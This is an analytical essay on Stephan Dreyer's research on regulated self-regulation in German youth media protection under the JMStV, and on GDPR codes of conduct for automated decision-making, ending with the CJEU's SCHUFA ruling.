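# Stephan Dreyer on co-regulation and regulated self-regulation of algorithmic systems

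## How regulated self-regulation works in German youth media protection

Under regulated self-regulation (*regulierte Selbstregulierung*), private bodies help enforce public rules. The state sets the goals in law and approves organisations that companies fund. Those organisations decide individual cases, and the state steps in when they fail. This is the German form of co-regulation, the wider European term for combining state rules with self-regulation, in which companies or their associations set and enforce their own rules. Germany's sixteen states have used it since April 2003 to protect children from harmful content in private broadcasting and online media, under a treaty between the states, the *Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag* (2002), or JMStV.

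Stephan Dreyer, a media lawyer in Hamburg who has also written on automated decisions and AI, both studies this arrangement and takes part in it. He has worked since 2002 at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (Hans-Bredow-Institut), and his 2018 doctoral thesis was on legal decisions under uncertainty in youth media protection. The institute's page *Dr. Stephan Dreyer*, updated in September 2026, lists his current posts at three self-regulatory bodies. At the FSM, which covers online services, he is legal spokesperson of the expert commission and of the complaints committee, which deals with alleged violations by member companies. At the USK, which covers computer games, he sits on the advisory board as a legal expert, chairs the committee that hears appeals against ratings, and reviews online games as a youth protection expert. He also chairs the board of trustees of the FSF, which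 covers television. Helping to decide cases gives him a close view of the system and some stake in its reputation.

### Between state control and self-regulation

The legal scholar Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem brought the term "regulated self-regulation" into German legal debate in the 1990s. Wolfgang Schulz and Thorsten Held, researchers at the Hamburg institute, then tried to make the concept usable for legislators in two reports for the federal commissioner for culture and media. The interim report, Schulz and Held (2001), *Regulated Self-Regulation as a Form of Modern Government*, starts from two pure types. Under command-and-control regulation, the state writes the rules and enforces them. Under self-regulation, the state stays out, assuming that society will reach the desired result without its help; the German press is their example. Regulated self-regulation combines the two. Companies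 do the regulating within a legal framework, and a public authority supervises the process and takes over if it breaks down.

They want a mixture of state regulation and self-regulation mostly because the state is weak on its own. Companies resist rules that ignore their interests, and some can move to a country with laxer laws. Regulators often know less about an industry than the firms in it. It is also hard to require initiative and commitment by law. Under pure self-regulation, however, a company's interests may not match the goals that the constitution or European law prescribes.

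The final report, Schulz and Held (2002), *Regulierte Selbstregulierung als Form modernen Regierens*, for which Dreyer supplied research on Malaysia and Canada, lists the conditions under which regulated self-regulation is most useful. The goal must not be so fundamental that the public expects direct state control. The companies' interests must overlap at least in part. There must also be some obstacle to ordinary regulation: a field that changes fast, such as media content, an authority that struggles to obtain information, or a legal limit on what the state may do. The legal limit is especially important in Germany because the constitution keeps broadcasting free of state control. The conditions do not include a large number of companies, and in 2001 Schulz and Held reported that they had found no industry structure that completely blocked self-regulation.

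The state cannot let a private body decide on content that the constitution obliges it to ban, for instance because the content violates human dignity. The state also cannot regulate questions of good taste on television, which are left to voluntary self-regulation alone. Ordinary youth protection lies between these cases, and there the legislator can choose whether to use regulated self-regulation.

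Much of the evidence came from Australia, where broadcasters and telecommunications companies write codes that a public authority registers. Schulz and Held found the Australian codes about as strict on paper as the German rules. They did not systematically check whether companies obeyed the codes, relying instead on interviews with 18 experts, including people from the regulators and the industry. From the interviews they learned that self-regulation had failed over interconnection, the terms on which telephone companies link their networks, because the firms' interests differed too much, and that some powerful companies had used the procedure to delay decisions.

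The practical lessons were that companies need an incentive to take part and that the threat of state regulation has to be real. The second lesson comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's work on "responsive regulation", in which regulators can rely on persuasion when they hold strong sanctions in reserve.

Schulz and Held also distinguished three designs. In a code model, the authority registers the industry's rules. In an organisation model, it approves the body that applies rules. In a supervision model, it helps companies audit themselves. They classed the planned German treaty as an organisation model because the states intended to recognise bodies that would judge individual programmes and websites under state law.

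A few years later the institute needed a sharper boundary, this time for a comparison across Europe. For the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Study on Co-Regulation Measures in the Media Sector* (2006), written for the European Commission under Schulz's direction, national correspondents described about 70 systems, and the team had to decide which of them were co-regulation. The test has two halves. On the private side there must be lasting organisations, rules or processes. They must influence decisions, beyond merely giving advice, and the companies or groups subject to the rules must run them at least in part. The link with the state must then meet four criteria:

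- the system serves public policy goals, such as the protection of minors;
- a legal connection, for instance a statute, a regulator's guideline or a contract, ties the private system to state regulation;
- the state leaves the private side real discretion;
- the state uses resources such as power or money to influence the outcome.

These criteria excluded many arrangements. Sweden's Media Council only advised the state, and SAFENET, a Greek internet safety initiative, worked without state influence. In Cyprus, the state had adopted a code of journalistic ethics, but the industry's later changes to the code did not carry over into law, so the industry had no discretion left. German youth protection met the criteria, and the study used it as an example of a system that rests on law as a whole. The team treated effectiveness as a separate question.

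### Recognition, and what a company gains by joining

The states' media authorities carry out supervision under the JMStV through a joint commission, the KJM. It has ten expert members: six from the media authorities, two specialists in technical youth protection appointed by those authorities, and two from the states' youth ministries. Members serve for five years and take no instructions. Employees of broadcasters and online providers cannot join.

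A self-regulatory body applies to the KJM for recognition. Under § 19 of the *Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag* the KJM must grant it if the body meets these conditions:

- its examiners are independent and competent, and include people from social groups with a particular concern for youth protection;
- a large number of providers supplies adequate resources;
- its guidelines are fit to secure effective protection in practice;
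- its rules of procedure settle the scope of review and the possible sanctions, and let certain youth welfare organisations ask for a review of decisions;
- it hears the company before deciding and gives written reasons;
- it runs a complaints office.

In the German model, the large number of providers is therefore a funding rule. The treaty text gives no reason for it, but a body with many paying members clearly depends less on any one of them.

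Companies founded the FSM in 1997, and it has held state recognition since 2005, according to its 2019 comments on a draft media treaty, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf der Rundfunkkommission der Länder für einen „Medienstaatsvertrag“*.

For a company, the main attraction of membership is protection from direct state action. If the KJM believes that an online provider has broken the youth protection rules, and the provider belongs to a recognised body or has submitted to its statutes, the KJM must first put the case to that body. Under the statutes of the FSM (2024), a company that wants the FSM to handle KJM allegations counts as a full member. A provider with fewer than 50 employees, or with fewer than ten million visits a month, can also have the body perform the duties of the youth protection officer it would otherwise have to appoint. Whenever the authorities accuse a provider of a violation,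 they must point out that it could join a recognised body and explain the legal consequences.

### When the KJM must accept a decision

To preserve the protection while still allowing the KJM to object, the treaty gives the self-regulation body a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*), a range of judgement within which the KJM has to accept the body's decision rather than decide the case again. The KJM may act against a member company only if the body's decision, or its failure to decide, exceeds the legal limits of that range.

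German courts apply a limited standard of review in disputes about examinations. They do not re-mark a candidate's paper, but they intervene if the examiners broke the rules of procedure or let irrelevant considerations affect the mark. In 2002, Schulz and Held recommended this standard for the planned treaty. They argued that the KJM should catch "outliers" and otherwise leave decisions alone, because a company will only join a system whose decisions it can rely on. They suggested that missing or defective reasons could allow a fuller review, and that the KJM might also intervene when a decision was obviously wrong.

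The states adopted the margin without defining its limits in the treaty, so the examination cases remain a guide to its meaning. The law article *Zum Beurteilungsspielraum der KJM bei der Bewertung von Jugendmedienschutzfragen* (2010) described it as still open whether the courts also owe the KJM a similar margin when they review its own decisions.

The protection does not cover the most serious content, such as child sexual abuse material, incitement to hatred or the glorification of war, against which the KJM can act immediately. This exception matches the limits Schulz and Held had set out on what the state may delegate. A broadcaster must do more than an online provider to be protected. It must show that it submitted the programme to a recognised body before transmission and followed the body's conditions. If prior submission is impossible, the KJM must consult the body before acting.

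The KJM can also act against the body itself. It can object to a decision that exceeds the margin and demand its annulment, or require a body that neglects its duties to perform them. If a body has wrongly approved a filter program or an age check, the KJM has three months to declare the approval void or impose conditions on the provider. The KJM reports a unanimous finding about the FSM from May 2019, in proceedings over the filter program JusProg. As a last resort, the KJM can withdraw a body's recognition in whole or in part, without compensation, if the body no longer meets the conditions or if its decisions as a whole depart from the treaty.

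### A complaint at the FSM

In a hypothetical case, a streaming service that is a member of the FSM offers a crime series on its website at all hours, with no age barrier. A mother complains that the series is too violent for children under 16.

The treaty allows the service to offer such a series but obliges it to ensure that children in the affected age group do not normally see it. The service can choose to install a technical barrier, attach an age label that filter programs can read, or show the series only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. So the dispute is about whether the series is likely to impair the development of children under 16, and reasonable people may disagree about that.

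The FSM's complaints office must pursue the complaint without delay. Suppose it passes the case to a complaints committee, as the FSM's statutes provide for allegations from the KJM. The committee hears from the service, watches the episodes, and explains its decision in writing. If it agrees with the mother, the service must restrict access, and the FSM can impose the sanctions in its rules of procedure.

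Now suppose that the committee disagrees and finds the series suitable from the age of 12, because the violence is brief and condemned in the story. The KJM would have said 16, but it has to accept the result because the committee followed its procedure and gave relevant reasons. If the committee had judged the series from a trailer, or had given weight to the service's advertising income, the decision would probably lie outside the margin and the KJM could act against the service directly. The KJM could also do so if the FSM had never made a decision. A breach of the age rules can bring a fine of up to €500,000.

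The case could also begin without a complaint. Jugendschutz.net, an office that the states and their media authorities finance, checks online content on its own initiative. When it suspects a member company of a violation, it notifies the FSM first. The FSM then has one week to open proceedings. If the FSM does nothing, jugendschutz.net informs the KJM.

The result would be different for a video that a user uploaded to a large platform. The current *Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag* excludes intermediary services, such as platforms that host other people's content, to the extent that the EU's Digital Services Act applies to them. The German procedure now matters most for providers that offer their own content.

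### Games on discs and games online

The USK works under two legal regimes. For games on physical media, the federal Youth Protection Act governs the age label on the box. The USK organises the examination, in which private examiners and the states take part, but the states' highest youth authorities issue the release and the label as official acts. Online, the USK acts as a recognised self-regulatory body under the JMStV. It makes its own decisions there, and the KJM supervises it within the margin of assessment, as it does with the FSM.

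Ratings can carry over from one regime to the other. If the states have not released a game for a certain age group, the JMStV presumes that the online version may harm that group too. In the other direction, a recognised private body's online rating can go to the KJM for confirmation. The KJM checks only whether the rating stays within the margin, and must answer within 14 days. Once it confirms the rating, the state youth authorities must adopt it for a disc with essentially the same content.

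The newest version of the treaty extends this work to software. It has been in force since 1 December 2025, according to the edition from Thuringia's media authority, TLM (*Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag*, 2025). App stores built into the operating systems that children commonly use will have to give apps an age rating from an automated system that a recognised body runs and the KJM has approved. This duty takes effect one year after the KJM announces which operating systems the duty covers, and later for some existing products.

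### The industry as its own judge

An obvious objection is that companies pay for the bodies that judge them. Such a body risks annoying its members by being strict, and it could instead protect them from the regulator while demanding little of them. This worry had some basis in the early years. In 2001 Schulz and Held noted that the FSM's code of conduct fell short of the statutory level of protection in some fields. They also warned of regulatory capture, in which officials who work closely with an industry may come to share its point of view.

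The finding about the FSM dates from four years before its recognition, so it is stronger evidence against self-regulation without a legal framework than against the treaty. Several of the treaty's rules address the objection. Examiners must be independent, and some come from outside the industry. Youth welfare organisations can have decisions reviewed. The publicly funded jugendschutz.net searches for violations, so finding them does not depend on the companies. Self-regulation bodies also have a reason to be strict enough to keep their recognition, since it is the one thing that makes membership valuable.

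These rules deal better with a single bad decision than with a consistent bias. If a body always chose the mildest rating it could defend, each decision might fall within the margin, and the KJM would have to accept it. The KJM could withdraw recognition on the ground that the body's practice as a whole had departed from the treaty, but that is a drastic step against an organisation on which many companies rely.

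Schulz and Held had foreseen the difficulty and proposed that the KJM also review random samples of decisions in full, without consequences for the companies concerned, only to learn how well the body was working. The number of samples could fall as the body proved itself. The treaty does not prescribe such sampling. It requires the KJM to report every two years on how the rules are carried out, and it now schedules an evaluation of the recent changes on labelling and operating systems. The KJM may therefore investigate whether a recognised body is lenient across hundreds of cases, but no rule requires it to do so regularly.

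## What Dreyer concludes from the youth protection system

### The 2007 evaluation

When the federal government and the states introduced the youth protection laws of 2003, they agreed to evaluate them after three years. They commissioned the Hans-Bredow-Institut to do this, and Dreyer was one of seven researchers on the project. *Analyse des Jugendmedienschutzsystems* (Brunn, Dreyer and colleagues, 2007) covers both the JMStV and the federal Youth Protection Act. Schulz, who led the team, and Held, who belonged to it, had both earlier recommended the regulated self-regulation they were helping to evaluate.

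The team first asked whether the organisations and procedures in the law suited its goals, and then how they worked in practice. It drew flow charts of the procedures and collected figures on the speed of decisions, the share later overturned, the number of complaints and the sanctions that followed. It also interviewed experts to help explain the figures. None of these indicators measures how many children came across unsuitable material, so the evaluation is better evidence of whether the institutions functioned than of how well they protected children.

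On the first point the result was fairly good. After some early scepticism, practically everyone involved had come to approve of regulated self-regulation, and their complaints concerned its details. The margin of assessment seemed to give companies the legal certainty they needed. The KJM had found only two cases in which the television body, the FSF, overstepped its margin, and none at the FSM. The FSM's clean record means little, however, because the KJM had referred only one violation by a full member to it. The KJM had doubts about the FSM's decision even in that case, since it dealt mainly with the company's age check and hardly at all with the content. The FSM had imposed no sanction because the company had since fixed the problem, and the KJM did not pursue the matter.

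Incentives to join were weaker than the model requires. The FSM's members were mostly companies that wanted a family-friendly image, or providers of adult content that wanted to stand out from less careful competitors. Several interviewees said that an online company outside the FSM ran little risk of punishment. The KJM's procedures were slow, partly because it made the decisions while the state media authorities heard the companies and enforced the results. In television, business interests could discourage a broadcaster from submitting a film, because a slot at 8:15 p.m. instead of after 10 p.m. could be worth several million euros in advertising. Responding to the evaluation in *Evaluierung des JMStV*, Frank (2008) similarly complained that most of the large German companies with extensive online services were still reluctant to join.

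The KJM also did not systematically check whether the self-regulatory bodies' decisions as a whole complied with the law. Its only sanction against a body was to withdraw recognition, which Brunn and colleagues thought it would very likely never do. They suggested milder steps, such as formal objections, public hearings, fines and the loss of some powers, and recommended spot checks. The states have since added milder steps to the treaty, but not compulsory spot checks.

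At the same time, the team thought that the KJM interfered too much in advance. Some of its guidelines were so detailed that they left the self-regulation bodies little room to develop their own standards, and some of its press releases anticipated cases that the bodies had yet to decide. Brunn and colleagues wanted the KJM to set procedural rules and add substantive ones only where self-regulation had failed, which would have meant more checking afterwards.

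The team was most critical of the rules on filter programs, which it considered a failure so far. The treaty let providers meet their duties by labelling content for a filter that the KJM had recognised, but after four years the KJM had not recognised any. The team proposed that the KJM approve individual modules, or approve whole programs for a short period on condition that their makers keep improving them.

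### Deciding when the harm is uncertain

Many of these disputes arise because people who decide on youth protection rarely know for certain how a film or website will affect a child. Brunn and colleagues point to uncertainty about the facts, about how children will develop and about the values by which to judge the outcome. Dreyer wrote his 2018 doctoral thesis on how legislators, regulators and self-regulatory bodies decide when the harm to minors is uncertain.

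A margin of assessment is needed because research cannot show the exact age at which a violent scene stops being harmful. The KJM therefore has no right answer to compare each rating with, and the law has to determine whose judgement counts. The German constitution guarantees people access to the courts against acts of public authority, so any margin that judges may not fully review needs a justification, which effective youth protection can provide.

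A television format about cosmetic surgery shows how uncertainty about harm becomes a dispute over what each body may decide. The KJM believed that the FSF had overstepped its margin in assessing three episodes. In interim proceedings, a Munich court partly sided with the broadcaster, but Bavaria's higher administrative court then ruled against it. The KJM had also published a general decision on such programmes. Berlin's administrative court held that this decision looked like a binding rule, which the KJM had no legal basis to issue. The treaty allowed general guidelines on broadcasting times for films but required case-by-case decisions for other formats.

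Uncertainty is a good reason to give someone a margin of discretion, but not to give it to a private body in particular, since the KJM's experts face the same uncertainty and do not depend on the industry for money. The case for a private body has to rest on its knowledge of the industry, its speed, or the constitutional limits on state control of content.

### The dispute over the treaty reform

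Dreyer and Schulz returned to that case when the states set out to reform the JMStV. The states published a first draft in April 2022 and a revised one in November 2023. Dreyer and Schulz (2023), in *Entwurf zur Reform des Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrages (6. MÄStV)*, argued that the revised draft weakened regulated self-regulation in four places:

- **Age verification.** The KJM and the recognised bodies had both reviewed systems that keep minors away from adult content since 2003. The draft appeared to give this power to the KJM alone.
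- **App ratings.** Providers of apps could not submit their own age ratings to a recognised body for review.
- **Operating-system controls.** Makers of operating systems would have to build in a child mode and file a declaration with the KJM that it met the requirements. No recognised body would examine it.
- **Automated rating systems.** A recognised body would have to supply the system that rates apps, and the KJM would approve it. Dreyer and Schulz expected app store operators to develop such systems and wanted the recognised bodies to review them.

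They saw no reason for the change because they thought the conditions for co-regulation, including a large number of providers, still held.

Their argument is strongest on age verification, where the draft would have taken an existing task away from the recognised bodies. They knew of no legal dispute between the KJM and a recognised body over an age verification review, and the KJM could still have intervened if a body exceeded its margin. They recommended that the treaty at least confirm the existing practice, and thought giving the task to the recognised bodies alone would strengthen the model further. This goes beyond the 2007 evaluation, which found arguments for both the KJM and the FSM and mainly recommended making the law clear.

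The case for the KJM is reasonable here. Age verification protects minors from pornography and other content that the treaty treats as more harmful than an ordinary violent film, so a mistake matters more. A single authority would also spare companies conflicting advice. Frank, who wanted the recognised bodies to have the power, described how companies could ask both the KJM and the FSM for an assessment while the two disagreed about the criteria. The absence of disputes would be more reassuring if the KJM had to examine samples of the bodies' decisions, because a regulator that does not look for errors will start few disputes about them.

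The argument that there are many providers is less convincing for operating systems, because only a few companies make the systems that most children use. A public authority could examine those products itself, but the draft did not clearly require the KJM to do so. The KJM only had to receive the declarations, which would probably not be public. Dreyer and Schulz proposed that the companies submit the child mode to a recognised body, which would test it and issue a seal. The KJM would then check that body's decision for errors. This form of co-regulation would have meant more scrutiny than the draft did. The KJM could also have tested the child mode itself, if it had the staff.

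Dreyer and Schulz also argued more generally that co-regulation tends to be unstable. Companies join self-regulatory bodies voluntarily, for the protection membership brings. If the state moves tasks to the KJM, membership becomes less valuable, and companies may leave or never join. The bodies then lose influence and, in the worst case, can no longer function. Parts of the treaty that depend entirely on them would then stop working too.

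The first step in this chain has some support, since the 2007 evaluation and Frank both found that the incentives were already weak, and companies had asked for recognised bodies to take on more tasks. The later steps are a prediction. Dreyer and Schulz wrote only that incentives might fall, and gave no figures on companies that had left or threatened to leave. Three of their four points also concerned new duties. The draft could withhold these from the bodies without reducing the protection members already had in disputes over content. A company that joined the FSM to avoid direct proceedings over its videos would still have had that reason to stay.

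Dreyer holds posts in self-regulatory bodies that would gain tasks if the states followed his advice. According to the opinion, his institute also helped to introduce regulated self-regulation into German and European media policy. These facts do not refute his argument, but they are reasons to ask for outside evidence on his predictions, especially the claim that the bodies could fail.

### Who should write the technical rules

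The operating-system rules also raised the question of how much technical detail belongs in a treaty that sixteen state parliaments have to ratify. The draft's child mode would let parents set one age level for a device, which would then block unsuitable apps and turn on search engines' safe search in the browser.

Dreyer and Schulz found several problems in this design. A video service with four user profiles would not know which of them the device's age setting referred to. The makers of operating systems would have to rely on search engines to keep offering a safe search function. A child could also open the web version of a blocked app in the browser. In *Diskussionsentwurf zur Novellierung des Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrages (JMStV)*, their opinion on the first draft, Dreyer and Schulz (2022) had already pointed out that Windows and macOS let users install software from outside the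 system's own store, and that the draft had no systematic solution for this.

Dreyer and Schulz concluded in 2023 that legislators should leave such details to technical standards bodies, expert panels or self-regulatory and co-regulatory organisations. These bodies know the subject better, can foresee practical difficulties and can revise a rule faster than a legislature. Dreyer and Schulz added, without offering data, that industries widely accept technical standards and therefore comply with them.

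The history of age verification gives their view some support, because the FSM, a private body, left room for new technology and the regulator, the KJM, did not. In 2003 the KJM decided that checking a person's age always required personal contact, for example at a post office counter, although Germany's Federal Administrative Court had treated personal contact as only one possible method. According to Frank, the FSM's complaints committee held in 2004 that personal contact was necessary only given the technology of the day, and accepted in 2006 that a webcam check could suffice under certain conditions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice later took up that decision.

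But the same example shows that the choice is not purely technical. A stricter check keeps out more minors but is more trouble for adults. Somebody has to decide how many errors are acceptable, and engineers and company representatives have no special authority to do so. The legislator or the KJM could set the level of protection and leave the means to others. Dreyer and Schulz proposed a partial version of this, in which the KJM would issue the requirements for age verification and review them regularly. But the KJM would first need the agreement of the recognised bodies, which would give these industry-funded organisations something close to a veto.

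### From single items to a provider's precautions

All these procedures grew out of a system in which reviewers judge one film, programme or website at a time. Newer laws increasingly require services to take adequate precautions. Since 2021 the federal Youth Protection Act has required platforms with user-generated content to take measures such as reporting channels and safe default settings. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms that minors can use must take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect minors' privacy and safety. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create for minors.

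The change was made because some harm does not come from content that a reviewer could examine in advance. For example, a reviewer cannot read a harmful message that a stranger will later send to a child through a game, but can check whether the game lets strangers contact children and how easily a child can block or report them.

In their 2022 opinion, Dreyer and Schulz criticised the states for largely ignoring this development. The first draft relied mainly on prohibitions. They objected that it lacked duties of care that would let providers choose from a wide range of measures according to their service, its functions and its users. The later draft mentioned risks to "personal integrity", a term for dangers such as unwanted contact, but kept them out of the age rating. Dreyer and Schulz wrote in 2023 that including these risks would extend the review from content to whole services and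 their functions, and would require difficult changes in how providers and recognised bodies work. They suggested that codes could supply the missing criteria.

A recommender system, which chooses the videos a user sees next, shows how difficult the change could be. A hundred dieting videos in a row may be unsuitable for a 12-year-old even if each one is suitable by itself. A committee cannot watch the "programme", because every user gets a different one and it changes from day to day. It would have to study the default settings, run test accounts and ask the company for data on what minors see. Then it would have to judge, without a fixed threshold, whether the company's precautions were sufficient.

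This also makes the margin of assessment harder to supervise. If a committee rates a series without watching the episodes, the KJM can easily recognise the error. The KJM would find it much harder to tell whether a committee obtained enough data about a recommender system, or whether the company chose data that favoured it. A self-regulatory body may get better access because companies trust it, but a public authority that can compel disclosure depends less on their goodwill. The arguments from industry knowledge and from independence therefore both become stronger.

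### What the states adopted

The reform that took effect in December 2025 followed only part of Dreyer and Schulz's advice. It kept the draft's division of labour on automated ratings, in which the recognised bodies have the important task of running the systems and the KJM approves them. Dreyer and Schulz had wanted the recognised bodies to review the systems instead. Leaving approval to the KJM makes some sense, since a body that operates a rating system can hardly review it independently.

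The treaty seems closer to what Dreyer and Schulz wanted on age checks, since recognised bodies can approve these checks, subject to the KJM's review. They had also welcomed the plan to strengthen the KJM's technical expertise, partly because it could give the commission a better basis for issuing technical guidelines.

Their objections about legal powers are harder for the states to resolve. They argued that the federal government may have taken over the regulation of technical infrastructure with its 2021 reform of the Youth Protection Act, in which case the states could no longer impose duties on operating systems. They did not examine whether that reform was constitutional.

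The EU's Digital Services Act also limits the German rules, because it prevents member states from adding their own rules for intermediary services on matters it already covers, including the protection of minors. Dreyer and Schulz expected the app stores of the major operating systems to fall under the Act, so that the German duties could apply only to smaller stores offering their own apps and content. The labelling duty for apps would probably not cover social media either, which is especially popular with children. The treaty avoids an open conflict with the Act by excluding intermediary services, but as a result the new rules may have little effect on the largest companies.

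National standards still matter because the Act leaves it largely to national law to define which content is illegal. Dreyer and Schulz therefore wanted the JMStV's content rules to remain in force for that purpose, even where its other duties no longer apply. German bodies could then still help define what is unsuitable for children, while European rules would govern how large platforms' precautions are supervised.

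## Codes of conduct for automated decisions under data protection law

Dreyer and Schulz have also considered co-regulation for algorithmic decision-making (ADM) systems, which evaluate people and make or recommend a decision about them. In *Was bringt die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung für automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme?* (2018), they asked how far the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would protect people from the risks of these systems. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published the study a month before the regulation took effect in May 2018. The English edition, *The General Data Protection Regulation and Automated Decision-making*, followed in January 2019.

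### The limits of Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. Dreyer and Schulz read it as a prohibition that applies only under three conditions:

- software makes the decision without real human involvement;
- it uses personal data to do so;
- the decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly serious way.

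If one condition is missing, the special rules on automated decisions do not apply. A bank can therefore use a scoring program outside Article 22 if an employee makes the final decision and is genuinely free to depart from the score. Dreyer and Schulz thought it unclear what counts as a "decision" and when an effect is serious enough. They also noted that looking at each decision separately ignores the cumulative burden on someone whom many systems repeatedly treat the same way.

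The prohibition also has broad exceptions. A company may automate a decision if a contract requires it, if a law permits it or if the person explicitly consents. The company often writes the contract, so it can make automation look necessary. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person explain their point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to review the decision.

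These rights help people correct mistakes in their own cases but are a poor way to discover discrimination. Suppose a company's software selects candidates for interview from 5,000 men and 5,000 women with similar qualifications, and invites 1,000 of the men and 600 of the women. A rejected woman can ask how the system works and which factors counted in her case. But the software also rejected 4,000 men, and her own file may show nothing unusual. Only someone who can compare thousands of decisions will see the difference, and the GDPR does not give applicants or independent researchers a right to do that.

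Data protection authorities can inspect a company's programs and databases. Dreyer and Schulz accept that an authority could find discrimination against a group this way, because such discrimination violates the rights of many individuals. The authorities have less power over effects on society that no single company causes. The study's foreword retells a newspaper report about Kyle Behm, an American student with bipolar disorder who applied for part-time jobs in shops. Several companies turned him down because of a psychological test in their online applications. When many employers use similar software, one questionable criterion can exclude a person from much of the job market.

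### The proposal for codes of conduct

Dreyer and Schulz suggest, among other remedies, a code of conduct under Article 40. An industry association drafts rules that make the regulation's general terms concrete and submits them to the data protection authority. According to the text in ODO 24's *Article 40 GDPR*, the authority approves the draft if it complies with the regulation and provides appropriate safeguards, then registers and publishes it. A code for several member states also needs an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities cooperate. Under Article 41, a body accredited by the authority monitors the companies that sign. If the authority later fines a company that signed, its adherence to the code counts in its favour.

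Dreyer and Schulz give several reasons for using codes. Companies know their own systems, and self-regulation can respond quickly when technology changes. A single code can pursue goals that the state divides among different laws, and it can apply across national and EU borders. They add that, as in youth protection, companies often need a state framework before they regulate themselves effectively.

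A code could settle some questions that Article 22 leaves open, such as how much a human must contribute to a decision. It could also go beyond the GDPR. Dreyer and Schulz suggest that companies could commit to outside evaluation of systems that pose risks to society, a commitment that would address the gap they found.

They devote only about a page to the proposal and do not draft any clauses. Their English summary of the study, *The GDPR and algorithmic decision-making* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2019), omits codes of conduct.

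### An illustration: ranking job applicants

Under the proposal, an association of large employers might, for example, draft a code for software that ranks job applicants. The code might begin by defining human involvement. A recruiter would count as making the decision only if they read the application and had the time and authority to depart from the ranking. If recruiters open only the first 50 applications, the software has in effect rejected the other applicants.

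The code could then require each employer to give its rankings to a university team once a year. At the company in the earlier example, the team would find that the software invited 20% of the men and 12% of the women. The team would then investigate whether a legitimate job requirement explained the difference. If not, the employer would have to correct the software or stop using it.

The team could compare men with women fairly easily, but it would struggle to do the same for ethnic origin or disability. The GDPR restricts the use of such sensitive data, and a code cannot override the regulation. The kind of discrimination Behm experienced would therefore be among the hardest to detect.

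Someone would also have to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Dreyer and Schulz raise this problem when they ask who should translate fairness into something an evaluator can measure. Employers would benefit from a lenient threshold, and the GDPR does not set a stricter one that the authority could apply instead.

### Why companies might not sign

The advantage on fines matters only to a company that expects a fine. The margin of assessment also protects members of the FSM, yet many online companies saw little reason to join. The GDPR gives the monitoring body no such margin, so the data protection authority can investigate a signatory directly and reach its own conclusion.

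Outside evaluation would make a code even less attractive, because it costs money and could produce evidence that rejected applicants use in court. A company that stays out avoids both. Companies that already trust their software would probably sign first. Others might join because they want legal certainty about Article 22, their customers insist on it, or they fear a stricter law. An authority could try to use the wish for certainty as leverage, but it would have difficulty refusing a code that met the GDPR's requirements only because the code did not exceed them.

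It is also unclear who would enforce the additional duties. The monitoring body could suspend or exclude a company. The authority could punish violations of the GDPR, but not the breach of a promise that exists only in the code of conduct. Dreyer and Schulz acknowledge a similar limit elsewhere in the study, for systems that harm society without infringing anyone's individual rights. The authority can raise such harms but cannot order a change. An excluded employer could therefore lose some reputation and its advantage on fines but keep using the same software.

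### Other ways to examine a system

Most of the other measures that Dreyer and Schulz discuss depend less on companies' willingness to take part. The authorities could require more companies to carry out data protection impact assessments, in which a company examines the risks of a system before using it. Article 35 lets them list the kinds of processing that need an assessment, and they could include programs that only prepare a human decision. This would need no new legislation. But companies would still be assessing themselves, and Dreyer and Schulz did not examine whether the burden would be reasonable for small firms.

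They also propose confidential inspection by independent experts, modelled on court proceedings held *in camera*. The experts could examine data, source code or internal documents, and would be explicitly required to consider the effects on society. Because they would have to keep business secrets, the public would learn of their findings only indirectly. Their work might also overlap with the data protection authorities' work.

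Another method is to test a system from outside by sending it many artificial cases and studying its answers. For software that ranks applicants, testers could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or in a mention of a disability. This would not need sensitive data about real people, although invented applications may not resemble the ones a company receives. Companies would have to provide an interface for the tests, and Dreyer and Schulz leave open who would pay for the testing.

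Competition and consumer law could speed up enforcement, since competitors and consumer associations can take a company to court. But these claimants usually see only individual cases, so they would have trouble proving that a system discriminates. Dreyer and Schulz thought collective actions could give claimants a better overview.

Legally required inspections and outside testing seem more promising than a voluntary code for finding discrimination. A code could then settle practical details, such as the data format or how often to test. Dreyer and Schulz doubted whether data protection law, which exists to protect individuals, was the right place for such collective aims.

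The German Data Ethics Commission, an expert group that advised the federal government, relied more on legislation in its October 2019 opinion. It proposed five levels of regulation based on how much harm a system could do, from no special rules to a ban. From the second level up, operators would have to publish a risk assessment that also covered risks outside data protection. More dangerous systems could need approval before use, an idea related to the AI Act's later checks on high-risk systems.

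The commission still saw a role for codes. It suggested that the law could require operators to declare whether they follow an "Algorithmic Accountability Code" and to explain any departure from it. This would address part of the incentive problem, because companies could not ignore the code. They could still reject its rules and give a weak explanation, so regulation would have to rely mainly on legal duties.

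### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 for the first time, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out. The case, CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

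The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the agency could avoid Article 22 because it did not grant loans, while the lender might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court left it to the referring court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permitted this kind of scoring.

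The ruling extends Article 22 further than Dreyer and Schulz had expected. They had thought the prohibition did not cover systems that prepare a human decision, unless the human's role was a formality. They had also excluded cases in which someone other than the system's user processes the data, which is roughly how a credit agency works with a bank. A recruitment firm that sends rankings to employers may now be making automated decisions if the employers rely heavily on the rankings.

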